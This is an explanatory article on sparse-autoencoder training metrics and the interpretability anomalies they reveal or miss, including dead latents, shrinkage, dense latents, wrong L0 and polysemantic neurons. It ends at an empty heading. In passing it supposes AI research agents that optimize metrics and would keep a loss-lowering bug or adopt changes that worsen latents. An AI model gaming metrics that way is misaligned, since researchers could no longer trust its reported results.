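# Which interpretability anomalies show up in automated metrics and which in qualitative inspection

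## Sparse autoencoders, their training statistics and what counts as an anomaly

Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain a neural network's behaviour from its internal computations. Researchers in the field have repeatedly found results that did not fit their assumptions. They noticed some of these anomalies in metrics logged automatically during training, and found others by reading examples, checking a tool against labelled cases or looking at a plot. Most of the assumptions concern one tool, the sparse autoencoder (SAE), so this section starts with how it works.

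A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each layer produces a list of numbers for every token, called its activations. In the simplest case, each number is the output of one neuron. The whole list is hard to study because the space of possible combinations grows exponentially with the list's length. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic (2023) saw no way to search or enumerate such a space unless it can be broken into independent components that a person can understand one at a time.

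Neurons were the obvious candidates for those components. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) spent thousands of hours studying the neurons of InceptionV1, an image classifier, and found many they could interpret, such as neurons that fire for curves at a particular orientation. They proposed that the fundamental unit was the feature, a property that the network represents as a direction (a weighted combination of neurons), and that a single neuron was often just the most convenient case. But some neurons were polysemantic, meaning that they responded to several unrelated things, which made single neurons unreliable as units of analysis.

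Bricken and colleagues started from the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a network may represent more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own combination of neurons. An analyst then has to recover many features from a smaller number of neuron activations, which is impossible in general but feasible if only a few features are present on any one token. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are based on that assumption. An SAE is a small network that rebuilds a model's activations from a few active units, called latents, out of a large set. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 latents on 8 billion activation vectors from a one-layer language model with 512 neurons, and studied one SAE with 4,096 latents in detail.

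### The equations, worked by hand

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, give the basic SAE in three lines:

$$h = \text{ReLU}(W_E\,x + b_E)$$

$$\hat{x} = W_D\,h + b_D$$

$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda\,\|h\|_1$$

The first line is the encoder. It multiplies the activations *x* by a matrix of weights, adds an offset and replaces negative results with zero (the ReLU function), which gives one number per latent. The second line is the decoder. It produces the rebuilt activations *x̂* by adding up the directions of the active latents, each multiplied by its latent's value. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the third line, which is the squared error plus a sparsity penalty. The penalty is the sum of the latents' values, and λ sets how much the penalty counts relative to the squared error.

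Take a model with two-number activations and an SAE with three latents. The latents' directions are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), each of length one, and the decoder offset is zero. For activations (x₁, x₂) the encoder computes x₁ − x₂ for latent 1, x₂ − 2x₁ for latent 2 and x₁ + x₂ − 2 for latent 3, and sets negative results to zero. Four tokens give:

| Token | Activations | Latents 1, 2, 3 | Rebuilt | Squared error | Active latents |
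| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | (2, 0) | 2, 0, 0 | (2, 0) | 0 | 1 |
| B | (0, 1) | 0, 1, 0 | (0, 1) | 0 | 1 |
| C | (3, 4) | 0, 0, 5 | (3, 4) | 0 | 1 |
| D | (2, 1) | 1, 0, 1 | (1.6, 0.8) | 0.20 | 2 |

**Reconstruction loss** is the mean squared difference between the original and the rebuilt activations. Only token D contributes, with a squared error of 0.4² + 0.2² = 0.20. Averaged over the four tokens, the loss is 0.05. Some researchers also average over the coordinates, which gives 0.025 here. Bricken and colleagues do this, and on their 512-neuron layer it changes the figure by a factor of 512. To make the loss easier to compare across models, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, divide it by the error of always guessing the mean activations. That baseline is about 3.44 per token here, so the normalized loss is about 0.015.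 Other researchers report this as explained variance, here 98.5%.

**L0** is the average number of latents active on one token: (1 + 1 + 1 + 2) / 4 = 1.25.

**Feature density** is the share of tokens on which a latent fires. Researchers also log it during training as a firing rate. Of the four tokens in the example, latent 1 fires on A and D, latent 2 on B, and latent 3 on C and D, so their densities are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.5. Densities always sum to L0, so the average density is L0 divided by the number of latents and adds no information beyond L0. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Emotion Control in Text-to-Speech* (2026) reports an average density of 32/4096, or about 0.0078, for an SAE built to keep exactly 32 of 4,096 latents active, which confirms that the constraint worked. To learn about particular latents from density, researchers have to look at how the values spread around that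 average.

A **dead latent** is one that no longer fires on any input. Researchers can't test every input, so they count a latent as dead if it doesn't fire within a fixed window. Gao and colleagues used a window of 10 million tokens, as did *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026). The text-to-speech study used one million. Bricken and colleagues used 12,500 training steps of 8,192 activation vectors each, or about 102 million vectors. A latent that fires on average once in 20 million tokens would count as dead more often than not under the 10-million window but almost never under the 102-million one, so dead-latent counts from different papers are not directly comparable.

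Researchers want to keep L0 small, but the loss penalizes the sum of the latents' values (L1) instead. As Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, training follows the slope of the loss, and a count of active latents has a slope of zero almost everywhere. L1 has a usable slope, but it is an imperfect substitute for the count. Token D above uses two latents and has a penalty of 2, while token C uses only one and has a penalty of 5. The directions must also keep length one. Otherwise an SAE could halve every latent's value and double the length of every direction, which would halve the penalty without changing the reconstruction or the sparsity. Gao and colleagues avoid the penalty by keeping only the *k* largest latents on each token. The researcher then chooses L0 in advance, so its logged value adds no new information.

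The SAE could have rebuilt token C, (3, 4), as 3 of latent 1 plus 4 of latent 2. It used 5 of latent 3 instead, which is sparser and gives a lower loss. The loss does not depend on whether the model itself represents token C as one thing or as two things at once. It is therefore useful to distinguish a feature, which is a property or structure that the model itself represents, from a latent, which is a unit of the SAE that may or may not capture a feature. Much of the literature does not make this distinction. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists neurons, directions, SAE units and the nodes of circuits among the things researchers have called features.

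Experiments also support the distinction. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) moved latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one. Some of them improved the smaller SAE's performance, so the smaller SAE had missed information. They also trained an SAE on the decoder directions of another SAE and found that latents of a large SAE often break down into combinations of latents from a smaller one. According to Barez and colleagues, often fewer than half of the latents stay the same when only the random seed changes. A list of latents is therefore one of several workable decompositions.

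### How Anthropic judged its autoencoders in 2023

Machine-learning researchers can usually tell whether a method works from one easily measured number, such as the loss on held-out data. Bricken and colleagues looked for an equivalent for sparse autoencoders and found nothing satisfactory.

The first candidate metric for choosing between SAEs came from information theory. It defined the best decomposition as the one that minimizes the total information of the autoencoder and the data together, much as a good compression scheme gives the shortest full description of a file. In real training runs, this total did not generally correlate with how interpretable the latents seemed to a reader or how sparse they were. An SAE with hundreds of latents active on each token and a low reconstruction error could have a lower total than an SAE with fewer active latents and a higher error. Anyone who chose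 an SAE by this score could therefore have ended up using hundreds of latents at a time to describe a layer of 512 neurons, which is hardly easier to read than the neurons.

The team fell back on four signals, one of which was manual inspection of whether the latents made sense to a person. Under the team's rubric, a rater interprets a latent from text on which it fires, at all strengths, and from the output tokens it makes more likely. The rater then scores confidence, consistency and specificity, for a total of up to 14. Adam Jermyn, a co-author, scored a random set of latents by hand. Inspection was slow, and its verdicts could change, since some latents that made no sense at first became understandable on a closer look.

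They relied most on feature density in their daily work. They plotted the densities of all latents as a histogram on a logarithmic scale to see how many latents the SAE had recovered and how rare the rarest were. They called density an extremely useful guide, but their evidence was anecdotal. Density seemed to agree with their subjective sense of which SAEs were good, so their trust in the statistic rested on inspection. They also said that too much about the distribution remained unclear to them for it to give a clear signal of progress.

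Researchers began measuring reconstruction loss because SAEs were meant to explain what a layer does, and an SAE that reconstructs the layer badly cannot do that. But a low loss does not by itself show that an SAE explains the layer well. Gao and colleagues give the extreme example of an SAE with infinitely many latents and one active per token. It could assign each possible activation its own latent and reconstruct everything perfectly, yet it would have no structure worth studying.

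A related measure compares the damage to the model's text prediction from replacing its activations with the rebuilt ones to the damage from deleting them. This can greatly overstate an SAE's quality, because deletion does so much damage. Gao and colleagues' largest SAE scored 98.2% when they inserted it into GPT-4, but a model could reach the resulting language-modelling loss with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute. Bricken and colleagues had also warned that their own percentages were overestimates.

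Toy models were the fourth signal. These are small artificial problems in which the team knew the true features and could check whether an SAE found them. They were crucial to the early progress, but they offer no direct check on a real language model, because nobody has the list of its true features.

The team acknowledged that this was a working compromise and described themselves as "wandering in the dark" to some extent. Measuring interpretability was slow, so they tuned their SAEs mostly by proxy metrics, measurable stand-ins for the faithful and understandable latents they wanted. Researchers have not since found a single metric that suffices. In 2025, Karvonen and colleagues still took it as given that no ideal metric existed, and they considered the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction necessary but not sufficient for judging an SAE.

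### What counts as an anomaly

The term "anomaly" comes from the philosopher Thomas Kuhn's account of science, in which researchers solve puzzles within a shared framework until enough results accumulate that the framework cannot explain. In *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic*, Sharkey (2025) applies this account to interpretability and identifies polysemantic neurons as the anomaly that ended the period in which researchers worked neuron by neuron. An anomaly in this sense is a result that conflicts with what the current unit of analysis leads researchers to expect. Sharkey offers the history as rough and partly subjective, but this definition does not depend on its details.

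What counts as an anomaly therefore depends on the unit of analysis. Someone who takes SAE latents as the unit expects each latent to be in use, to stand for one feature, and to fire wherever that feature is present. They also expect every feature to lie along a single direction. Any of these expectations can fail. A high reconstruction loss early in training is a poor score but not an anomaly, because it violates none of them.

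For each anomaly there are three things to find out:

1. What first exposed it?
2. Could a metric already in use have shown it?
3. Did anyone build a metric for it afterwards?

Some anomalies show up in qualitative inspection but not in automated metrics. In the four-token example, suppose that A is a Korean word and D is a piece of computer code, so that latent 1 fires on two unrelated things. If both were Korean words instead, reconstruction loss, L0 and the densities would be the same, because none of their formulas includes the meaning of a token. Dead latents, however, can be found just by counting firings.

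Some anomalies are only partly visible in automated metrics. A metric may change without identifying the cause. Higher reconstruction loss, for example, has many possible explanations. The logs may also contain the relevant information, but people miss it because they check only the average and don't plot the distribution.

Somebody has to know what to count before a metric can detect an anomaly. This is easy to forget once researchers track the metric, because the anomaly then looks like something metrics detect. For example, Karvonen and colleagues' benchmark includes a score for feature absorption, in which a general latent fails to fire on cases it should cover because a more specific latent has taken over its role there. They adapted the score from a study of that failure. Barez and colleagues now advise researchers to report the share of dead latents, the rate of duplicates and the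 stability across random seeds alongside reconstruction loss.

AI agents already run their own SAE experiments, though Tan, He and colleagues (2026) found in *SAEScientist-Bench* that they perform well below an expert baseline. If such an agent works by improving its metrics, would it notice an anomaly that doesn't show up in them?

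## Evidence from training statistics: dead latents, shrinkage and excessive firing

Such an agent would be most likely to detect dead latents, which it can find just by counting how often each latent fires. Other anomalies show up only indirectly in the logs, and in several cases the logged metrics improved while the latents got worse.

### Dead latents

During training, a token changes a latent's weights only if the latent fires on it. Otherwise the ReLU outputs zero and would still output zero after a small change in the weights, so the gradient for those weights is zero. When the latent does fire, the sparsity penalty lowers its activation. If the latent's direction doesn't yet improve the reconstruction enough to offset the penalty, its activation keeps falling until it fires on no tokens. The latent is then dead, because no token can update its weights.

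If training lowers the offset of latent 2 from 0 to −2 in the three-latent SAE from the previous section, latent 2 fires on none of the four tokens. No other latent fires on token B, so the SAE rebuilds B as (0, 0). The average squared error rises from 0.05 to 0.30 and L0 falls from 1.25 to 1. A stronger sparsity penalty could have had the same effect on both numbers, but the dead-latent count, one in three, distinguishes a dead latent from that case.

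Bricken and colleagues noticed latents dying during training, so they periodically resampled them. They identified latents that had not fired for many steps and reset their encoder weights to match activations that the SAE reconstructed poorly. This let an SAE of a given size represent more features.

Resampling did not keep up as SAEs grew. In the January issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), a series of informal research notes, Jermyn and Templeton wrote that the dead share rises with size and that very large SAEs could easily have more than half their latents dead even with resampling. They proposed "ghost grads", an extra loss term that gives dead latents a training signal although they don't fire:

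1. Run the SAE as usual and compute the residual, the part of the activations that it failed to rebuild.
2. Run it again with only the dead latents, here those that have not fired for 2 million tokens. Replace the ReLU with an exponential function, which is always positive and always has a slope.
3. Scale the output to half the length of the residual.
4. Compute the squared error between the residual and this output, rescale it to the size of the normal reconstruction loss, and add it to the total.

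Jermyn and Templeton's ghost grads method pushes dead latents to reconstruct what the live ones miss. The resulting SAEs had very few dead latents, often none. Jermyn and Templeton also compared SAEs with equal numbers of live latents, because a low dead count doesn't prove that the revived latents are useful. In that comparison, ghost grads did as well as resampling or better. The method roughly doubled the computation.

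Gao and colleagues found that without countermeasures, up to 90% of latents were dead and reconstruction loss was substantially worse. They also cited an Anthropic SAE in which only 12 million of 34 million latents were alive. In their own SAEs, Gao and colleagues initialized each latent's encoder weights as a copy of its decoder direction and added an auxiliary loss that trains the highest-scoring dead latents to reconstruct the SAE's remaining error. With both changes, 7% of the latents in an SAE with 16 million were dead, or about 1.1 million.

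Dead-latent rates have since fallen. In the April issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Conerly and colleagues reported fewer than 1% dead latents in SAEs with up to a few million latents, without resampling or ghost grads. Instead of fixing the length of each decoder direction at one, they multiplied each latent's value by that length inside the penalty, so an SAE cannot lower the penalty by shrinking values and stretching directions. They also raised the penalty gradually from zero.

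The January recipe in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) included a small loss on every latent that doesn't fire, and set each latent's starting offset so that about 10,000 latents in total fire on each input. *Beyond Task Success* (2026), a study of models that control robots, also describes an auxiliary loss on inactive latents, with a weight of 1/32. Countermeasures against dead latents have become standard in training code. Researchers could develop them by tracking one number, as long as they also checked that the live latents were useful.

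### The ultralow-density cluster

A latent that fires very rarely, but at least once within the chosen window, does not count as dead. When Bricken and colleagues plotted a histogram of latent densities, they found many such latents in a group separate from the ordinary ones. The latents in this group, the ultralow-density cluster, had no obvious interpretation. In very wide SAEs, the cluster contained most of the latents.

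Neel Nanda replicated the work and found about 60% of his latents in the cluster, which he defined as the latents that fire on fewer than one token in 10,000. He found no truly dead latents, so his SAE would have scored perfectly on a dead-latent count even though most of its latents contributed very little. Removing the cluster reduced the share of loss that the SAE recovered only from 92% to 91%.

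The histogram showed the cluster but not its cause, so Nanda looked at the weights. The encoder vectors in the cluster were nearly parallel, and 97.5% of them had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with the cluster's average, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. The decoder vectors looked random. A second SAE with a different random seed had a cluster along almost the same direction, with a similarity of 0.96. Nanda found this the strangest part, because it suggested something real about the language model. He could not find a meaning for the shared direction in the texts that activated it. When he forced a new SAE to stay perpendicular to it, another cluster formed along a different direction.

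Templeton, Batson and Henighan offered an explanation in the February issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024). The latents in the cluster have almost all their encoder weight on a few neurons that are only weakly active across the whole dataset. Ordinary latents have similar weights on those neurons but also large weights on others. They hypothesized that the latents in the cluster had never learned a useful decoder direction, and that each time one fired, training made it less likely to fire again, which pushed its weights on all the other neurons towards zero.

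The shared direction arose because Bricken and colleagues' SAE subtracts the decoder offset from the activations before encoding them. A neuron that hardly ever varies therefore contributes nearly the same nonzero number on every token, and an encoder weight of the opposite sign turns that number into an extra negative offset. If 20 such neurons each contribute 0.1, weights of −0.5 on all of them lower the latent's input by 1 on every token. Training can silence many latents this way through the same neurons, which makes their encoder vectors end up parallel.

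Anthropic called this account preliminary but confirmed some of its implications on larger models. If it is right, the direction appeared with both seeds because the two SAEs had the same architecture and could use the same quiet neurons, and it need not be a feature. An agent that tested whether latents were real by comparing encoder vectors across seeds would have accepted the whole cluster. Anthropic concluded that the cluster was another result of the sparsity penalty silencing latents before they become useful, which also produces dead latents.

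### Shrinkage

The penalty also distorts the latents that survive. Suppose that one latent fires on a token, that its direction has length one and points exactly along the activations, and that its correct value is *x*. For a positive value *f*, the loss on this token is

$$(x - f)^2 + \lambda f$$

The slope with respect to *f* is −2(*x* − *f*) + λ. Setting it to zero gives

$$f = x - \frac{\lambda}{2}$$

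If *x* is less than λ/2, the loss rises with every positive *f*, so the best value is 0.

Token C in the earlier example, (3, 4), should give latent 3 a value of 5, but with λ = 1 the loss is lowest at 4.5. Exact reconstruction gives a loss of 0 + 5 = 5, while a value of 4.5 gives 0.25 + 4.5 = 4.75. A latent that should have a value of 1 gets 0.5, and one that should have 0.4 gets 0. The penalty lowers every value by 0.5, down to a minimum of 0, so weak signals lose a larger share and the weakest disappear.

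Wright and Sharkey derived this effect in *Addressing Feature Suppression in SAEs* (2024). They averaged the squared error over the *d* coordinates of the activations, which changes the amount subtracted to λ*d*/2, or 0.512 with their settings of λ = 0.002 and *d* = 512. Statisticians had described the same shrinkage decades earlier in the lasso, a form of regression with the same kind of penalty, so researchers knew what to look for before they measured anything.

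Reconstruction loss includes the error from shrinkage but doesn't separate it from other errors. Wright and Sharkey used a more specific measure, the length of the reconstructed activations divided by the length of the originals. In SAEs for Pythia-70m, a six-layer language model, this ratio was between 0.84 and 0.89 in the first five layers and above 0.99 in the last.

A low ratio can also mean that latents are missing. If an SAE has no latent for one part of token C and reconstructs (3, 4) as (0, 4), the ratio is 0.8, although the 4 is correct. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby, 2025) defines a measure, γ, that separates the two cases. It is the single factor by which to divide the reconstructions to get the lowest squared error, and a γ below 1 indicates shrinkage. For (0, 4), γ is 1, because no rescaling brings it closer to (3, 4). For token C with a value of 4.5,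 γ is 0.9.

Gao and colleagues tested for shrinkage directly by keeping the decoder and the set of active latents fixed and searching for the activation values that gave the best reconstruction. These values tended to be higher than the original ones in SAEs with the L1 penalty, but not in SAEs that keep the *k* largest latents and have no penalty.

To correct shrinkage, Wright and Sharkey trained the decoder a little longer without the penalty, together with a scaling factor for each latent. They left the encoder unchanged so that the same latents fired on the same tokens. Reconstruction error fell by about 9%. Replacing the model's activations with the SAE's output still made its text predictions worse, but the increase in perplexity was about 24% smaller. When they let the encoder train as well, sparsity collapsed.

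The correction also showed a gap in the theory. The formula above does not include a latent's firing rate, so rare and common latents of the same strength should shrink equally. But in the layer that Wright and Sharkey studied, the scaling a latent needed had a correlation of 0.79 with the logarithm of its firing rate. Frequent but weak latents needed the most correction, which went against their prediction. They had considered interference between latents in the encoder, but they expected it to affect mainly rare latents, and they did not expect a correction that left the encoder unchanged to fix it.

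### Reconstruction errors compared with random errors

Shrinkage is one reason why an SAE's reconstructions differ from the original activations. In 2024, Wes Gurnee tested how much these errors affect a model's predictions relative to their size. He replaced activations in GPT-2 small with the SAE's reconstructions and measured how far the model's next-word probabilities moved, using KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. Any error moves the probabilities somewhat, so he compared this shift with the one caused by random points at the same distance from the original activations.

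For SAEs on the residual stream (the running total that GPT-2's layers read from and add to), the reconstructions changed the model's predictions 2.2 to 4.5 times as much as the random errors did. The gap remained after the length of the reconstructions was corrected, so shrinkage was not the cause. It also remained when Gurnee changed only one token, which ruled out the accumulation of errors across tokens. For SAEs on attention outputs, the ratio was only 0.9 to 1.7. Reconstruction loss could not have revealed these differences because Gurnee made the random errors the same size as the SAE's errors.

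The size of the gap depends heavily on the choice of control. *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (2024) confirmed the gap against noise spread evenly over all directions. But a model's activations vary much more along some directions than others, so evenly spread noise falls largely on directions that may matter little to the model. Compared with random errors that followed the statistics of real activations, the SAE's errors looked much less abnormal. The difference nearly vanished in layer 6, though results varied by layer. Lindsey had already called evenly spread noise arguably a weak baseline in Anthropic's April 2024 notes.

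The errors are systematic. Engels, Riggs and Tegmark report in *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* that a linear function of the original activations can predict about half of the error vector and more than 90% of the variation in its length. Larger SAEs also reconstruct mostly the same contexts poorly as smaller ones do. But the follow-up on GPT-2 gives less reason to think the errors are unusually harmful. An agent that had run only Gurnee's control would have reported a more alarming result than the later controls support.

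### Better scores, worse latents

Human researchers also use loss to guide their work. Conerly and colleagues wrote that their April 2024 work explicitly aimed to lower loss and did not address the fact that loss is not the final goal. They were generally pleased with any change that consistently cut it by 1%. They also warned that L0 could be unstable. In some cases, training twice as long with half the latents changed the squared error and the L1 penalty by less than 1% but lowered L0 by 30%. Someone comparing those runs by L0 would have seen a large improvement even though the loss barely changed.

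Earlier that year the same group had found a change that improved both numbers and made the SAE worse. In the February notes, Jermyn and colleagues tried to prevent shrinkage by replacing the L1 penalty with

$$\frac{A}{B}\tanh(Bf)$$

For small values of *f*, this penalty rises with a slope of *A*, like L1, so it still discourages weak firing. For large values it levels off. With *A* = *B* = 1, the slope is 1 at *f* = 0 and about 0.01 at *f* = 3, so the penalty does very little to shrink strong activations.

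The new penalty gave a better trade-off between L0 and the share of the model's loss recovered, often by a wide margin. An agent that tracked only those two metrics would have adopted it. But the latents were much harder to interpret, which the team eventually traced to latents that fired very often. The most frequent were active on more than 10% of tokens. The team varied both constants over a wide range and tried several small changes to the architecture, but could neither fix the problem nor explain it. If the cause were simply that tanh penalizes strong activations too little, turning the penalty up far enough should have removed the frequent latents, and it did not.

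Anthropic's team could not have detected the frequent firing from L0, because L0 is only the sum of the latents' firing rates. An SAE with 10,000 latents has an L0 of 50 if every latent fires on 0.5% of tokens. It also has an L0 of about 50 if 200 latents fire on 20% of tokens each, which contributes 40, and the other 9,800 fire on about 0.1% each. Logging each latent's firing rate would have distinguished these cases and given an agent a reason to read some examples, but the agent could not have determined from the rates alone whether frequent firing is a fault. In Anthropic's case, the team interpreted the latents first, and the firing rates then helped to explain what they had seen.

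Anthropic's January 2025 recipe uses a tanh penalty with a learned threshold below which each latent stays off. The 2024 failure therefore seems specific to one combination of penalty and architecture, and does not rule out tanh penalties in general.

A bug in ghost grads, an extra loss term meant for dead latents, also improved the training loss. Conerly reported in the February notes that the bug had marked every latent as dead for the first steps of training, so the term had acted on all of them. When the team removed the bug, the loss got worse. An agent rewarded for lower loss would have had no reason to look for the bug and a good reason to keep it if it found it. Firing rates could have exposed the bug, since a latent that fires regularly cannot be dead. An early push on every latent may really help training, so the lower loss was not necessarily misleading, but it could not show that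 the code no longer matched the method's description.

The benefit of ghost grads did not last either. The method had been a big improvement on one-layer models but made little difference in first tests on larger ones. The March 2024 issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* reported that other changes and bug fixes had since lowered the loss, and that several earlier improvements no longer gave a meaningful gain. The team changed its view of ghost grads, among other methods.

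The limiting case is Gao and colleagues' degenerate SAE, which has unlimited latents and one active per token. An agent free to choose the number of latents would keep moving towards it. Firing rates would reveal this solution, because if each of 8 billion distinct activation vectors had its own latent, each latent would fire once and almost all of them would count as dead under any window in use. Gao and colleagues also conclude that comparing loss across widths is not a fair test for ordinary SAEs, because a wider SAE reaches a low loss more easily.

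In the January notes, Jermyn and colleagues came close to the limiting case when looking for features in small networks that classify handwritten digits. They reached a low reconstruction error only by allowing many active units per image or by using about as many units as there were images. Many units still looked interpretable, each matching a way of drawing a particular digit. The team could not tell whether these were features of the network or just clusters of similar images.

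### Latents that fire on more than a tenth of tokens

Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) argue in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* that penalizing frequent firing would often remove real features. Researchers have tried such penalties, and an agent might reasonably add one after the tanh episode made frequent firing look like a fault. The paper defines "dense" latents as those that fire on more than 10% of tokens, and studies them mainly in SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 2B.

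Their main experiment tested whether dense latents come from the training procedure or from the model. They found the space spanned by the dense latents of a late-layer SAE, erased that part of the activations, and trained a new SAE on what was left. If training itself produced dense latents, new ones should have appeared, but almost none did. As a control, they erased the space spanned by an equal number of ordinary latents, and the new SAE learned dense latents as before. Both results held for two SAE sizes, and longer training did not reduce the number of dense latents.

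Dense latents also tend to come in pairs that point in nearly opposite directions. A latent's value cannot be negative, so an SAE needs two latents to represent a quantity that varies in both directions along a line. Sun and colleagues scored pairs of latents by multiplying the similarity of their encoder vectors by the similarity of their decoder vectors. Most dense latents scored above 0.9 with another latent, especially those that fired on more than 30% of tokens.

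Some dense latents carry signals that make sense once one knows what to test for. Some track the distance from the start of the sentence, paragraph or text, which is relevant on every token. Others, near the output, make words that start with a particular letter more or less likely. In the layer used for the erasure test, 21 latents of this kind made up 20% of the dense latents. One pair tracks the model's uncertainty about the next word, and removing the pair's direction from the activations changed that uncertainty.

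Ordinary inspection would miss some of these. Certain middle-layer pairs seem to stand for whatever topics the current text is about. One pair followed casino facts and a search for a buyer in one text, then healthcare and a press conference in another. Sun and colleagues strengthened one latent of a pair while the model wrote a continuation, then asked a language model which latent's examples the continuation resembled. For the pairs that steered best, the judge found 2% to 5% of cases unclear when the examples came from the same text, and 53% to 80% when they came from other texts. A reader who compares examples from many unrelated texts, as researchers usually do, would probably call such a latent uninterpretable.

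The erasure test shows that dense latents depend on something in the activations, but this is weaker evidence than the paper's title suggests, because many rarer features added together could also fill that space. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that some dense latents may be noisy mixtures of this kind, and that dense latents may span the right space without lining up with the individual features in it. They have explained fewer than half of the dense latents they found. No one has shown that the frequent latents in Anthropic's tanh experiment were of the same kind. A high firing rate is a reason to investigate a latent, but it is not enough to decide whether to keep or remove it.

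### When the target for L0 is wrong

Researchers have usually treated L0 as a free choice, where lower values worsen reconstruction somewhat but make the latents easier to interpret. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) shows that setting L0 too low produces wrong latents, and that these get a lower reconstruction loss than correct latents would at the same L0.

For example, a model might have two features, A and B, along perpendicular directions, each with a value of 1 when present. Both are present on 40% of tokens, A alone on 10%, B alone on 10%, and neither on the remaining 40%. A correct description has an L0 of 2 × 0.4 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 1. Limiting the SAE to one active latent per token lowers L0 to 0.6.

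| Token | Share of tokens | Squared error with latents A and B | Squared error with latents A and "A+B" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both features | 40% | 1 | 0 |
| A alone | 10% | 0 | 0 |
| B alone | 10% | 0 | 0.5 |
| Neither | 40% | 0 | 0 |
| Average | | 0.40 | 0.05 |

The correct latents have eight times the reconstruction error of the mixed ones. The mixed latent points halfway between A and B, so it reconstructs the common combination perfectly and does so poorly only for the rare tokens with B alone. Training will produce the mixed latent, and a researcher who compares the two SAEs at equal L0 will prefer the SAE that has it.

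Chanin and Garriga-Alonso built artificial data with 50 known features, of which 11 were active on average. An SAE with an L0 of 11 recovered the features exactly. An SAE with an L0 of 5 mixed features together in every latent, yet its squared error was 2.73, lower than the 4.88 of an SAE built from the true features and held to the same L0. In a smaller test, they started training from the correct solution with an L0 of 1.8 instead of the true 2, and training moved the SAE away from that solution. They also proved that the correct solution is not a local minimum of the expected error when L0 is below its true value.

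Features that rarely occur together also get mixed, because a latent for one picks up a negative amount of the other. A latent for French poetry, for example, might contain a negative component of a Harry Potter feature. Too high an L0 also mixes features, but in the 50-feature test with an L0 of 18, many latents were still correct. SAEs that started with L0 too high and came down to the right value learned the correct latents, while SAEs that started too low did not fully recover.

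Too few latents can cause the same mixing. In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) found that an SAE with fewer latents than there are features merges features that tend to occur together. They also attribute this to reconstruction loss. They think both conditions, too few latents and co-occurring features, almost certainly hold for SAEs on language models. The sparsity penalty causes a related failure, feature absorption, which researchers found through labelled tests.

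Firing rates would not have helped much to detect this mixing. In the two-feature example, the mixed SAE's latents fire on 10% and 50% of tokens, which looks normal unless one already knows how often A and B occur. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso therefore built a new metric, the average absolute cosine similarity between all pairs of decoder directions. Latents that share pieces of the same features point in more similar directions, so mixing raises the average. In the two-feature example, the similarity is 0 for the correct latents and 0.71 for the mixed ones. In the artificial data with 50 features, the average was lowest at the true L0.

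Nobody knows the true L0 of a language model, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso compared the metric with an independent test on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. The test measures how well a few latents can solve more than 100 labelled classification tasks. As L0 fell below about 200, the average similarity rose sharply, and performance on the tasks peaked just before that rise. Many public SAEs have an L0 below 100, even for large models, so they conclude that most commonly used SAEs have too low an L0.

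For one layer of Gemma, the metric's curve is almost flat over a wide range of L0, so researchers can use it to rule out values that are clearly too low but not to identify the best one. The metric also agrees less well with the classification tasks at high L0. A single L0 may be too high for some latents and too low for others, which Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect happened in Gemma SAEs at an L0 of 750. Computing the metric also requires training a series of SAEs with different L0 values. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend it as one signal among several, most useful for models of biology or chemistry, where researchers may have no labelled tests.

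## Evidence from reading examples: polysemantic neurons

A single neuron in a model can respond to several unrelated features. Researchers discovered this by looking at the images and texts that activated individual neurons, without using a metric.

### Cat faces and car fronts

In *Feature Visualization*, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) investigated what a neuron in an image classifier responds to by starting from random noise and repeatedly adjusting the pixels to raise the neuron's activation. This usually gives one extreme image, which can mislead. One neuron's image looked like the top of a dog's head, including the eyes. When they generated several images at once and penalized similarity between them, some had no eyes, and the neuron turned out to respond mostly to fur texture. One photograph that activated it showed a spoon with a similar colour and texture.

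The method's images for unit 55 of layer mixed4e showed a stranger mix of cats, foxes and car bodies. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert took such neurons as a sign that single neurons may not be the right units for understanding a network.

Olah and colleagues argued in 2020 that the neuron responds to cats and cars separately, not to some subtle visual property they share, because the images showed a cat's eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts as distinct things. They also found evidence in the weights. In an earlier layer, one neuron detects cars by responding to windows above wheels. The next layer has no such car detector, and the car signal goes to several neurons that mainly detect dogs. The network therefore separates cars from animals before it mixes them. Mixing them lets the network use fewer neurons, and later layers can still tell cars from dogs as long as the two don't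 appear together.

Researchers had seen neurons like this before Olah and colleagues did. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* traces the observation to 2013, when Szegedy and colleagues found single neurons in vision models no easier to interpret than random combinations of neurons. *Softmax Linear Units* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) says that many people knew about polysemantic neurons but considered them uninteresting. They became a problem once researchers tried to explain networks neuron by neuron. If a neuron with five meanings feeds into another neuron with five meanings, the weight between them stands for 25 possible connections.

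Language models seem to have more polysemantic neurons. Bricken and colleagues describe a neuron in their one-layer model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to a website) and Korean text. These four have no obvious property in common, and nobody would have thought to test for this combination in advance.

### Why the loss gave no warning

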